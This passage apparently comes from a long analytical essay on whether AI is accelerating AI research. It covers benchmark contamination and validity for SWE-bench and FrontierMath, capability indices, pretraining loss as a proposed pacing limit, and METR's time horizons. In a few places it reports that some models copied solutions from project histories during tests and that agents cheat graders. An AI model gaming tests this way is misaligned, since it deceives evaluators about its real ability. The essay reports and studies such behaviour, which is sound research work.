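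In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from METR's result to estimate the increase in research labour behind it. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. A model's ability depends on both training compute and methods. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both labour and chips. If the two matter equally, the increase in labour has to be the square of the increase in pace. Allowing for uncertainty in METR's estimate, Cotra calculates four to nine times the labour, then raises this to perhaps ten times because the easy improvements get used up sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times.

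Ten is far above Kwa's 2.5, partly because Kwa used data from the spring and counted only coding. The rest of the difference may come from the starting figure. If Cotra's calculation uses 1.4 instead of 2, methods have to improve only 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast, which requires roughly three times the labour, before allowing for harder ideas. METR's two readings of its own data therefore lead to very different conclusions about how researchers at Anthropic now work.

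People still take part in the research in both pictures. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. The company told investors that it might meet this threshold very soon, and Cotra thinks it already has.

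### Patel's case from mathematics

In 2023 language models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In the autumn of 2026 an OpenAI model took 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics. Patel expects models to make similar progress in AI research.

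The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, objects that AI has begun to automate proofs but has shown very little sign of asking powerful questions or opening up new fields. Patel accepts this but concludes that AI can do a great deal without those abilities, since it solved a Millennium Prize problem without them.

Patel also thinks the missing ability matters less in AI research. Mathematicians value a proof largely for the ideas that come with it, because they want to understand their subject. AI companies will use any recipe that makes training cheaper or models smarter, whether or not anyone can explain it. Working through thousands of well-defined problems would therefore be worth far more to them than to mathematicians.

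Patel's example is the transformer, which the AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented two years earlier. Before the 2017 paper that introduced it, many researchers had identified attention, a technique for passing information between distant parts of a text, as a way to handle long sequences and split up the work of training. On this account, the invention required somebody to combine known ideas and keep trying, which current models have done successfully in mathematics.

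Patel's comparison with mathematics is persuasive about the kind of thinking AI research needs, but less so about how much computing power it takes to check an answer. A computer can check a formal proof with little computing power, and a correct proof stays correct. A new training method may work on a small model and fail on a large one, and finding out can take a great many chips. Anthropic's agents ran into this problem when their method for supervising stronger models did not carry over to commercial scale. Patel and Han gave a similar warning about their own study of small models. The comparison is therefore most convincing for ideas that researchers can test with few chips, such as faster training code.

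### Wu's objection: what should the agents improve?

There is no single test for general intelligence, as there is for whether a proof is correct. Cindy Wu, in a post that Patel answered on the podcast, argues that somebody has to define a metric before it can be improved. Turning a vague goal into something a model can train on without cheating takes carefully built data and environments, and Wu considers this most of the work of making AGI. An automated researcher with a poor metric would produce models that are very good at the wrong thing.

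Patel replies that good measures already exist. Pretraining loss is one, since a program can compute it exactly. Others could apply to any kind of AI, such as how quickly a system masters an unfamiliar video game, how many open mathematical problems it solves, or whether a system trained only on old texts can rediscover general relativity. Patel also thinks learning methods are general, so a real breakthrough should improve results on many measures at once.

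Patel says pretraining text has improved mainly through better filters and synthetic data, which machine-learning researchers can produce without being experts in medicine or law. An automated researcher could presumably produce them too.

This answers Wu fairly well for pretraining. It is weaker for the training after it, where companies still pay engineers to spend a week building a single task and agents still find ways to cheat the grader. Measures like the video games also become less useful once developers train for them, so a company would have to keep inventing new games and prevent its automated researchers from tuning the models to them. Patel's list is most useful as a set of cross-checks, because a method that only exploits one measure is unlikely to improve results on all the others.

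### Reed's "Goodhart Singularity"

Reed accepts that AI may soon automate AI research, but doubts that superintelligence would follow quickly. In Reed's scenario, automated researchers in a data centre would improve their models' benchmark scores and seem to approach superintelligence, while the models remained poor at most work outside the data centre. The scenario is named after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

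Reed thinks that models get good at what they can practise, and that companies lack the material for practising most of the work in the economy. Learning more efficiently from data can't solve this, because many tasks have no data. Reed doubts, for example, that any AI company could tell which of several drone designs would help Ukraine most. Language models can write compelling advice about the card game Dominion, but learning to write advice that looks good does little to prepare them to win a game.

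Reed thinks simulation doesn't solve the problem either. Researchers who don't understand a job can't tell whether a simulation of it is accurate. And some of the information doesn't exist yet, because it comes from the choices of millions of buyers, voters or competitors. Reed prepares for the board game Twilight Imperium for weeks, and says the plans fail within about five minutes because the other players don't behave as expected.

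The obvious reply is that a superhuman learner wouldn't need to practise in advance. It could be deployed knowing little about drones or customers and learn what it needed within days, where a capable new employee would take months. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects automated research to end AI models' need for so much data fairly quickly. Reed answers that nobody could develop such a learner without a wide range of real problems to test it on.

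That answer seems too strong, because researchers can test how fast a system learns using material they already have, including new programming languages, old scientific data and unfamiliar games like those of ARC-AGI-3. Reed also reported in May 2026 having seen no compelling evidence that reinforcement learning produces more than piecemeal gains. Since then, the experiments at Surge AI have found at least some transfer from office work to programming.

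Reed's point about missing information is harder to dismiss, because even a perfect learner has to wait for the results of an experiment on living cells, or for customers to decide whether they want something. These delays would slow progress least in work done entirely on a computer. They are a stronger objection to predictions of a sudden change in the whole economy than to predictions of AGI, if AGI is defined by the ability to learn.

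If Reed is right, the product business becomes more important to the pursuit of general intelligence. AI companies would need models working in offices, shops and factories to find out what the models get wrong, and customers who agree to share the results. Reed suggests that AI companies may have to enter one industry after another, or even run the businesses themselves, and that whoever holds good records of real work has more bargaining power than they realise. Much of this material is still out of reach. GitHub, for example, exempts business customers' data from training.

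### Does the loop run out of chips?

AI makes ideas easier to produce, but testing them still takes computing power. If every idea needs a fixed amount of chip time, a company with a hundred times as many ideas but no more chips must leave most untested. Greenblatt's rule gives a more optimistic estimate because better researchers can choose their experiments more carefully and design them to use fewer chips. Under that rule, a hundred times the labour on the same chips makes research about 13 times as fast.

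Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders don't know how closely METR was able to examine chips. Anthropic says chip production, the electricity grid and the connections between chips could hold back progress, though it doesn't consider a stall likely.

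The supply of chips is growing. Kwa estimates that computing power triples each year, which by Greenblatt's rule would make research 1.6 times as fast each year as the year before, even if the researchers got no better. A shortage of chips would then limit progress to roughly the pace at which companies can buy and install them, which is still rapid.

### Erdil and Kokotajlo

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated an over 60% chance that AI research would be done with no human involvement by the end of 2028 (Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*). In a conversation published on 27 November, Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disagreed mainly about what would happen after AI research was automated (Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*).

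| | Kokotajlo | Erdil |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid take-off to AI better than any human expert, before 2029 | Over 50% | 10–20% |
| Full automation | AI research: slightly more likely than not in 2027 | In general: median of 2040 |
| Expected in 2027 | Superintelligence | AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store, and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed |

The two dates for full automation are not directly comparable, since Kokotajlo's concerns AI research alone.

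Erdil traces the disagreement to the idea of a software-only singularity, in which chips and real-world data stay roughly fixed while AI uses them more efficiently to make still better AI. This loop would continue through many orders of magnitude before it stops, and ten years of progress might take six months. Erdil doesn't think the evidence justifies much confidence in this scenario. Kokotajlo is somewhat uncertain, but thinks progress is more likely than not to accelerate a lot once AI research runs without people.

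METR's assessment can't settle the matter because Anthropic's supply of chips was growing fast throughout. A doubled pace could reflect a feedback loop that will keep gaining strength or one that works only while the company keeps adding hardware. The most useful evidence would come from a company that published how much computing it used for research alongside its models' progress. Kokotajlo's view would gain support if progress kept accelerating while the supply of chips grew no faster than before, and Erdil's would gain support if progress rose and fell with that supply.

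## Why can benchmark scores rise without an equal rise in general ability?

METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration depends on benchmark scores, and its two figures may differ because competitors had tuned their models to the tests more than Anthropic had. The same doubt applies to almost any published score. Researchers invented benchmarks to compare methods, but companies now also use them to advertise models. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares scores to résumés and leaderboards to performance reviews, because customers and investors rely on them to choose between models. A company therefore has a reason to raise its model's score even if the model gets no better at anything else. A company can also do this by accident.

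### How researchers built SWE-bench

SWE-bench, for years the standard benchmark for coding agents, tests whether a model can repair real software. To build it, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a program) from 12 popular open-source Python projects. They kept those that maintainers had accepted, that resolved a reported problem and that edited the project's tests. They then ran those tests before and after each change, and kept only the changes that made at least one failing test pass. This left 2,294 changes, each of which became a task.

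The model gets the problem report and the code, which averages 438,000 lines. Hidden tests then grade its repair, as in the calendar example. In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. It was given only files picked by a simple search program and could not run anything.

Some tasks were unfair because their tests required details that the report didn't mention. In 2024 OpenAI had 1,699 tasks each reviewed by three software engineers, and published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Companies soon quoted their scores on it in most of their model announcements. By February 2026 the best score was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier, and OpenAI stopped reporting its scores on the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: many of the tasks that models still failed had faulty tests, and models had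 seen some of the answers in training.

### Answers in the training data

The projects in SWE-bench are public, so their code, bug reports and repairs end up in pretraining text. A model trained on a repair may be able to reproduce all of it, or just the name of a function that the hidden tests require.

To check for such memorization, OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced some repairs or task descriptions. Gemini reproduced one task's description and repair when given little more than the task's ID number.

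This proves contamination but doesn't show how much it raised scores. A better clue is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a new setting called "edit_only", which the problem report didn't specify. The model's reasoning mentioned that this setting had appeared in a later version of the software. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the best score rose in those six months. But GPT-5.2 may have solved some by luck, and older models may have solved some too.

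Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, measured the effect by disguising the code. They reworded the problem reports, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote the parts near the bug, without changing the program's behaviour.

| Model | Original tasks solved | Disguised tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
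| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% |

Gemini's drop is the largest, probably in part because the researchers tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of memorisation. Renaming alone lowered the other three models' scores by 6 to 7.4 points. The models also had to explore more. One repair took 217 actions instead of 37, although the model reached the same solution.

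Strange names might make any code harder to follow, so the researchers also disguised 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 with the disguise and 19 without it. If it had lost the same share of its successes as on SWE-bench Verified, it would have solved 14 or 15 of the disguised tasks. This suggests that the disguise itself doesn't make tasks much harder, but with so few successes the result could be luck.

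The disguise removes general familiarity with a project as well as remembered answers. An engineer who has worked on Django, the web framework behind nearly half of the Verified tasks, would also be slower if someone renamed everything in it. The drops of 6 to 14 points therefore measure the effect of familiarity with the projects, including remembered repairs. That familiarity is useful to a company that uses Django, but it doesn't help with private code that the model has never seen.

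The evidence for older academic tests is weaker. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 100 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, to describe their subjects indirectly. The average accuracy of six models fell by 7 points on the rewritten questions. But rewriting can make a question harder or change its answer, and the paper's breakdown by subject gives an average drop of 11.5 points instead of 7.

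Companies can remove exact copies of test questions from their training data, but Song and colleagues point out that this leaves paraphrases, online discussions, fragments of solutions and synthetic text from other models that were exposed to the questions.

### Practising for the test

A model can also do unusually well on a benchmark because it has practised very similar tasks. Jimenez and colleagues demonstrated this in 2023. They collected 19,000 more repairs from 37 other projects and used them to train a version of Code Llama, an open model from Meta. None of these projects were in the benchmark, so no answers had leaked. Before the training, the model typically answered with placeholders or unrelated code. Afterwards, when the researchers supplied the files that needed editing, it solved 91 tasks, compared with 110 for Claude 2, a leading general assistant, even though it was still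 a small, specialised program that could do little else.

Branford and Kraft report a suspicion that developers now choose training examples because they closely resemble SWE-bench. Such examples are easy to buy, since most coding tasks on the market for training environments are built the same way as those in SWE-bench. Models gain real skill from this training, but only some of it carries over to other work, as in the experiments at Surge AI.

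In February 2026 OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks in several programming languages. Models' scores on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some have tests so lenient that an incomplete repair passes, while others have tests that require things nobody could infer from the description.

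*SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit, concludes that 15–24% of the benchmark's tasks are unsolvable as written. If so, a model that relied only on the description and the code could score at most 76–85%, and the best models were already in that range. Some of them may have met unstated requirements by remembering the original code or by having practised on tasks with similar quirks. The score alone doesn't show how much of a model's result came from this rather than better programming.

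Some models have engaged in reward hacking during a test, rather than during training, by looking up the answers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

### Who had the FrontierMath questions?

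Keeping questions secret prevents most contamination, as long as the companies being tested don't have them either. Epoch AI commissioned FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, from experts and published results for it in November 2024. Only 12 of the problems are public, according to Our World in Data.

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced its model o3 and advertised its FrontierMath score. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, and Branford and Kraft write that it had agreed with Epoch AI to keep their partnership quiet until o3's release. After criticism, Epoch AI disclosed in January 2025 that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and could see the problems and solutions except for a held-out set of 50 (Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*). Epoch AI was still preparing the held-out set at the time and could not yet use it to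 check o3's result. OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems.

OpenAI denied using the problems to develop o3, and there is no public evidence that it did. But a company can benefit from such access without training on the problems. It can test several versions of a model on them and release the one that scores highest, much as Meta tried 27 variants on Chatbot Arena.

A held-out set makes it possible to check for this. If a model does much better on the 250 problems its developer has seen than on the 50 it hasn't, that access may have inflated the score. But 50 problems can reveal only a large advantage, because a score of 25% on them has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

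When OpenAI announced its score in December 2024, readers had no way of knowing that the company owned the test. Branford and Kraft argue that the deal "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation", but that goes too far for results published after the disclosure, because readers now know who owns the questions and Epoch AI has problems whose solutions OpenAI can't see.

### Choosing the tasks and the harness

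Companies decide which results to publish and how to run the tests. OpenAI's score for GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified covered 477 of the 500 tasks, and Anthropic's for Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered 489. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes such omissions as fairly common, because some tasks don't run reliably on every developer's computers. If all 23 tasks that OpenAI omitted were counted as failures, a score of 75% on 477 tasks would become 71.6% on the full 500. The real effect is probably much smaller. Epoch AI itself leaves out 16 tasks and calculates that this changes GPT-5 mini's score by 0.1 points.

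Anthropic also left out tasks that showed signs of memorisation when it calculated Claude Opus 4.7's headline scores, according to *SWE Atlas* (2026). This makes the scores more trustworthy but harder to compare with those of other developers.

OpenAI may have had a commercial motive to stop publishing SWE-bench Verified scores, since Anthropic's models had led the benchmark for most of its history. But OpenAI published examples of contamination from its own model as well as from competitors' models, so its argument doesn't depend on its motives.

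The harness affects scores far more than a few missing tasks do. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) collects scores for the same models in different harnesses.

| Model | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.3% | 70.2% |
| GPT-4o | 23% | 33.2% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 33% | 57.6% |

A harness can help by showing the model only a hundred lines of a file at a time, by catching the model's editing errors, or by generating several repairs and picking the best. Some of these aids would help with any program, while others suit only this benchmark. The lower scores can also be misleading, because some models failed tasks merely by calling the tools incorrectly. DeepSeek's gap of almost 25 points therefore partly reflects how poorly the model worked with Brand and Denain's tools.

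Epoch AI replaced its harness in February 2026, and scores rose significantly. Its main graph now shows only results from the new version, because comparing January's scores with March's would have shown apparent progress even without a new model.

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, avoids this problem by running every model in the same simple harness, as its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains. This makes the results easier to compare, but they may underestimate a model whose developer trained it for particular tools, as Cursor did with Composer. Customers will normally use such a model with those tools.

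### Repairs that pass the tests and fail review

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) is the source of Reed's claim that maintainers would reject almost half of the repairs that pass. METR recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 repairs by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them.

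Maintainers also reject some repairs written by people. METR included 47 human repairs that the projects had already accepted, and the maintainers reviewing them accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by this human baseline. If maintainers would accept a model's repairs for 34% of the tasks it attempted, its adjusted score is 34/68 = 50%.

On average, the adjusted scores were 24.2 points lower than the automatic grader's. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Many of the rejected repairs had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, which a customer might tolerate. Others passed every test but broke something else in the program or didn't solve the reported problem.

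The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer normally revises a repair after review. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults and doesn't claim that the models were incapable of acceptable work. The study also includes no model newer than 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, so companies can evidently improve that too.

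Forecasts depend on whether the gap between the automatic score and maintainers' acceptance is growing. If it stays at 24 points, scores overstate what models can do but still show how fast they are improving. METR found that maintainers' acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic score, but this estimate is uncertain, with a standard error of 5.5 points. The difference shrinks to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1, when only the leading model of each period is included. The study is therefore good evidence that scores overstate ability, but much weaker evidence that they overstate how fast it is improving.

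Automatic graders also reject good work. OpenAI examined 138 Verified tasks that its model o3 didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in at least 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests import a function called "get_annotation" that isn't in the task description, so a correct repair fails if it uses a different name. The faulty tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark, well above the 5–10% that Brand and Denain had estimated in 2025. A score near 80% can include repairs that no maintainer would accept and leave out others that work.

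### Tests of what is easy to grade

SWE-bench required each task to include a change to the tests, which favoured small, isolated bugs, and a later review removed tasks with vague descriptions. As a result, 87% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are bug fixes, and reviewers estimated that an experienced engineer could finish about nine in ten within an hour. Brand and Denain conclude that even a near-perfect score would leave system design, new features and creative problem-solving untested.

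Many other benchmarks have similar limits. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 to examine their construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure. Twenty-nine experts answered a standard set of questions about each benchmark.

| Feature | Share of benchmarks |
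|---|---|
| Defines the ability it measures | 78% |
| Scores at least partly by exact match with a set answer | 81% |
| Presents evidence of construct validity | 53% |
| Uses statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Almost half of the definitions that did exist were contested. Researchers disagree about what "reasoning" and "harmlessness" mean, so a model can improve on one test of reasoning but not another, and both results can be correct.

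Choosing tasks because they are easy to get causes further problems. About 27% of the benchmarks did this for at least some of their tasks. Bean and colleagues give the example of a school mathematics contest that forbids calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a high score doesn't show how well a model would perform with harder numbers.

Two experts judging the same benchmark often disagreed, so the percentages are approximate. The review also ends in 2024 and covers academic papers, so it is a poor guide to newer tests of long office and coding tasks. Still, very few of the benchmarks included an estimate of uncertainty, and a lead of one or two points on a benchmark without one may be due to chance.

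### Splitting a 20-point gain

Suppose a company's old model scores 50% on a public coding test and its new model scores 70%. Engineers can find out how much of the gain is specific to that test by writing a second test, with the same kinds of task, after both models have finished training. They check that the two tests are equally hard by running a third model, trained before the public test existed, which should score about the same on both. They then run the old and new models on the second test in the same harness.

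| | Old model | New model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public test | 50% | 70% | 20 points |
| Fresh test | 46% | 58% | 12 points |
| Advantage on the public test | 4 points | 12 points | 8 points |

Of the 20-point gain on the public test, 12 points also appear on fresh tasks that neither model could have seen, and the other eight depend on the public test. The old model scores four points lower on the fresh test than on the public one, and the new model scores 12 points lower. Testing only the new model could therefore suggest that 12 points of the gain were false, rather than eight.

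The fresh test needs to be large. With 500 tasks, the 12-point gain has a margin of error of roughly six points. With 100 tasks, the margin is about 14 points, so the whole 20-point gain could still be real. Running both models on the same tasks narrows these margins somewhat.

Even the 12 points may overstate the gain in general ability. The fresh test uses the same format and the same kind of grader, so the engineers can't tell from it whether the company trained its model on thousands of similar repairs. To find out, they would have to test both models on a different kind of work.

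### Real gains behind the scores

Most of the rise on SWE-bench probably reflects real improvement. After Chen and colleagues disguised the code, the models still solved 75% to 92% as many tasks as before. Models have also gone from fixing one bug in fifty to fixing most of them, and memory of a few repairs can't explain a gain that large.

Rankings also often stay the same on a new test. DeepSeek's model stayed far ahead of both GPT models on the disguised tasks, but the two GPT models, which were only about two points apart on the original tasks, swapped places. Large differences in score are therefore more trustworthy than small ones.

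Kearns argues that combining many benchmarks can give a good estimate of an ability even if each test has faults, because the errors tend to cancel out. This works for random errors, such as wrong answer keys, but less well for contamination and practice, which usually raise scores on many tests at once.

Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years, and they recommend secret questions and tests that change every month. OpenAI points to GDPval, a benchmark of professional work in which experts write the tasks privately and trained reviewers judge the results. This costs much more than automatic testing.

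A narrow benchmark may be the right one for someone buying a coding agent. An employer with a backlog of small Python bugs needs to know how many of them a model can fix, and can build a private test from last month's repairs. Training the model on similar bugs is fine from the employer's point of view, because it makes the product better at the job. A model that solves 90% of such a test is worth paying for, even if it would score only 40% on a test of work it wasn't trained for.

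## Which measurements tell a forecaster about general progress?

An employer deciding whether to buy a coding agent can learn most of what matters by testing it on last month's bugs. A forecaster has the harder job of estimating how fast models are improving at work in general, including work for which nobody has yet tried to sell an AI product. No available measure shows this rate directly. The five in the table come closest, but commercial priorities distort each in a different way.

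| Measure | What it captures | How commercial priorities distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability index | Performance across many benchmarks | Companies train for popular benchmarks, many of which test coding and mathematics |
| Pretraining loss | How well a model predicts text before post-training | Companies keep models small so that they are cheap to serve, which raises the loss |
| Length of tasks a model can finish | Persistence and accuracy on computer work | Most of the tasks are programming, where companies concentrate their training |
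| Paid freelance projects | Whether finished work would satisfy a client | Companies can buy practice on similar projects |
| Revenue | What customers pay for | Prices, competition and the supply of chips matter as well as ability |

### How a capability index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) can compare two models that never took the same test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. Each model has an ability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is

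score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

If a model's ability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the formula gives a score of 50%. The slope depends on how much the benchmark's tasks differ in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, the slope is steep, and scores rise quickly from near zero to near 100% as models pass that level. The curve is the same as in the Bradley-Terry formula, with a benchmark in place of the rival answer.

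A computer adjusts the abilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. Adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, so the researchers had to fix the scale. They gave WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

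GPT-4 has an estimated ability of 1.60, so the formula predicts that it will score 1 / (1 + e^−1.6), or 83%, on WinoGrande. The table adds three later models and an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 5.

| Model | Estimated ability | Predicted score on WinoGrande | Predicted score on the invented benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 83% | 1% |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 89% | 11% |
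| o3 | 2.51 | 92% | 51% |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 93% | 68% |

GPT-5 scores 10 points higher than GPT-4 on one benchmark and 67 points higher on the other, although the improvement in ability is the same. A large gain on a new benchmark may only mean that models have reached the level of ability where its scores rise fastest.

Epoch AI publishes the index on a different scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. It requires at least four benchmark results for each model. In theory, a gain of 10 points is equally impressive anywhere on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the size of each step comes from the statistical model's assumptions. Similarly, going from an IQ of 115 to 130 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. The order of the models is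 therefore more reliable than the distances between them.

A single number also hides specialisation. The common component behind benchmark scores accounts for only about half of the variation between models. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its overall ability predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test that involves images. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. A company can therefore raise its index score by improving mainly at what it sells, if enough of the benchmarks test it. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are economically valuable and widely used, which probably makes this easier.

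Epoch AI runs some tests itself and collects results from independent leaderboards, which reduces the bias from developers reporting only their best scores. It can't do much about developers who train for particular benchmarks, and it has some evidence that makers of open models do this more aggressively. Its separate indices for mathematics and software engineering help a little by showing whether a model's gain came mostly from one field.

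The same problem affects estimates of how fast AI is improving. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best ECI score grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as it had before. The length of tasks that models can finish also began growing faster later that year. The essay on the forum suggests that a shared flaw in measurement could explain both results, because researchers tend to design benchmarks around what current models can't yet do. The agreement between the two measures may therefore be weaker evidence than it would normally be.

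Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up in AI progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found no similar speed-up on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, though it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. Models had to solve these problems without outside tools, a setup that companies had not been training for. The acceleration is therefore well supported for work that a program can check, but much less so for other work.

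### What pretraining loss shows

Pretraining loss is an attractive alternative to benchmark scores because practice on benchmark questions after pretraining can't change it. On 22 November 2026 Pachocki published OpenAI's loss measurements back to GPT-3.5 and proposed that AI companies use such measurements to slow down together. Each company would adopt common limits and promise not to pass one until people could understand and monitor AI well enough. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and published the company's own loss curve.

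OpenAI tested 13 models on a fixed set of text from its own codebase that it had kept out of their training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that the models' loss on this text fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period must have come after pretraining. This fits Altman's admission that the company had fallen behind on pretraining. It also fits the economics of ChatGPT, since larger models usually have a lower loss but cost more to serve. GPT-4.5, the exception during those years, was unusually large. A flat loss curve can therefore reflect what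 a company chose to build for its customers rather than what it was able to build.

Anthropic compared loss with its own version of the ECI. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives these figures.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 140 |
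| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

The loss barely changed between GPT-4o and o3, but the index rose by 22 points. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of this gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a loss about 3% lower than o3's but scored 12 points lower on the index. It scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, which suggests that better pretraining also helps, although the two models' post-training differed too.

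A forecaster who watched only the loss would have missed most of the progress from GPT-4o to o3. The index showed that progress but not how general it was, because reinforcement learning trains models on problems with checkable answers, and benchmarks consist largely of such problems. (Anthropic's index uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's, according to a page of notes titled *Epoch AI*.) The two measures are most useful together. If the loss falls while the index rises, as in 2026, the new model probably has a stronger pretrained base as well as more reinforcement learning. If only the index rises, the gain may still be broad, but other tests are needed to show that.

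OpenAI's figures also have weaknesses. They measure loss on the company's own code, so putting more code into pretraining could lower the loss without improving the model much at history or law. The test set is small. Mowshowitz also mentions a change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens, and Toby Ord's worry that the sudden bend in the curve is an artefact of measurement. Each company tests on its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast the loss curves fall but not how low they are.

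Until now companies have had little commercial reason to manipulate the loss, because it isn't what customers pay for. A limit on the loss would give them a reason to make it look worse than it is. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a very capable model that works without the letter Z. If it always gave Z a probability of zero, the penalty for every Z in the test text would be infinite, and so would the average loss. Auditors would notice this trick, but subtler versions might be hard to tell from an ordinary change in training. Larsen and colleagues also think today's pretrained models may already be good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through post-training alone. If so, AI could become much more capable even after the loss stopped falling.

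Forecasters also often use estimates of training compute as a proxy for ability, but these have turned out to be less accurate than many assumed. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, some far fewer, and that outsiders had often guessed too high (quoted in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026)).

### How long a task can a model finish?

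METR measures a model's ability in hours of human work. It estimates how long a skilled person needs for each task in a large collection, has a model try the same tasks, and fits a curve that links human time to the model's chance of success (METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). The model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time.

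In a simple version of the curve, the chance of success on a task of t hours is

1 / (1 + t/h)

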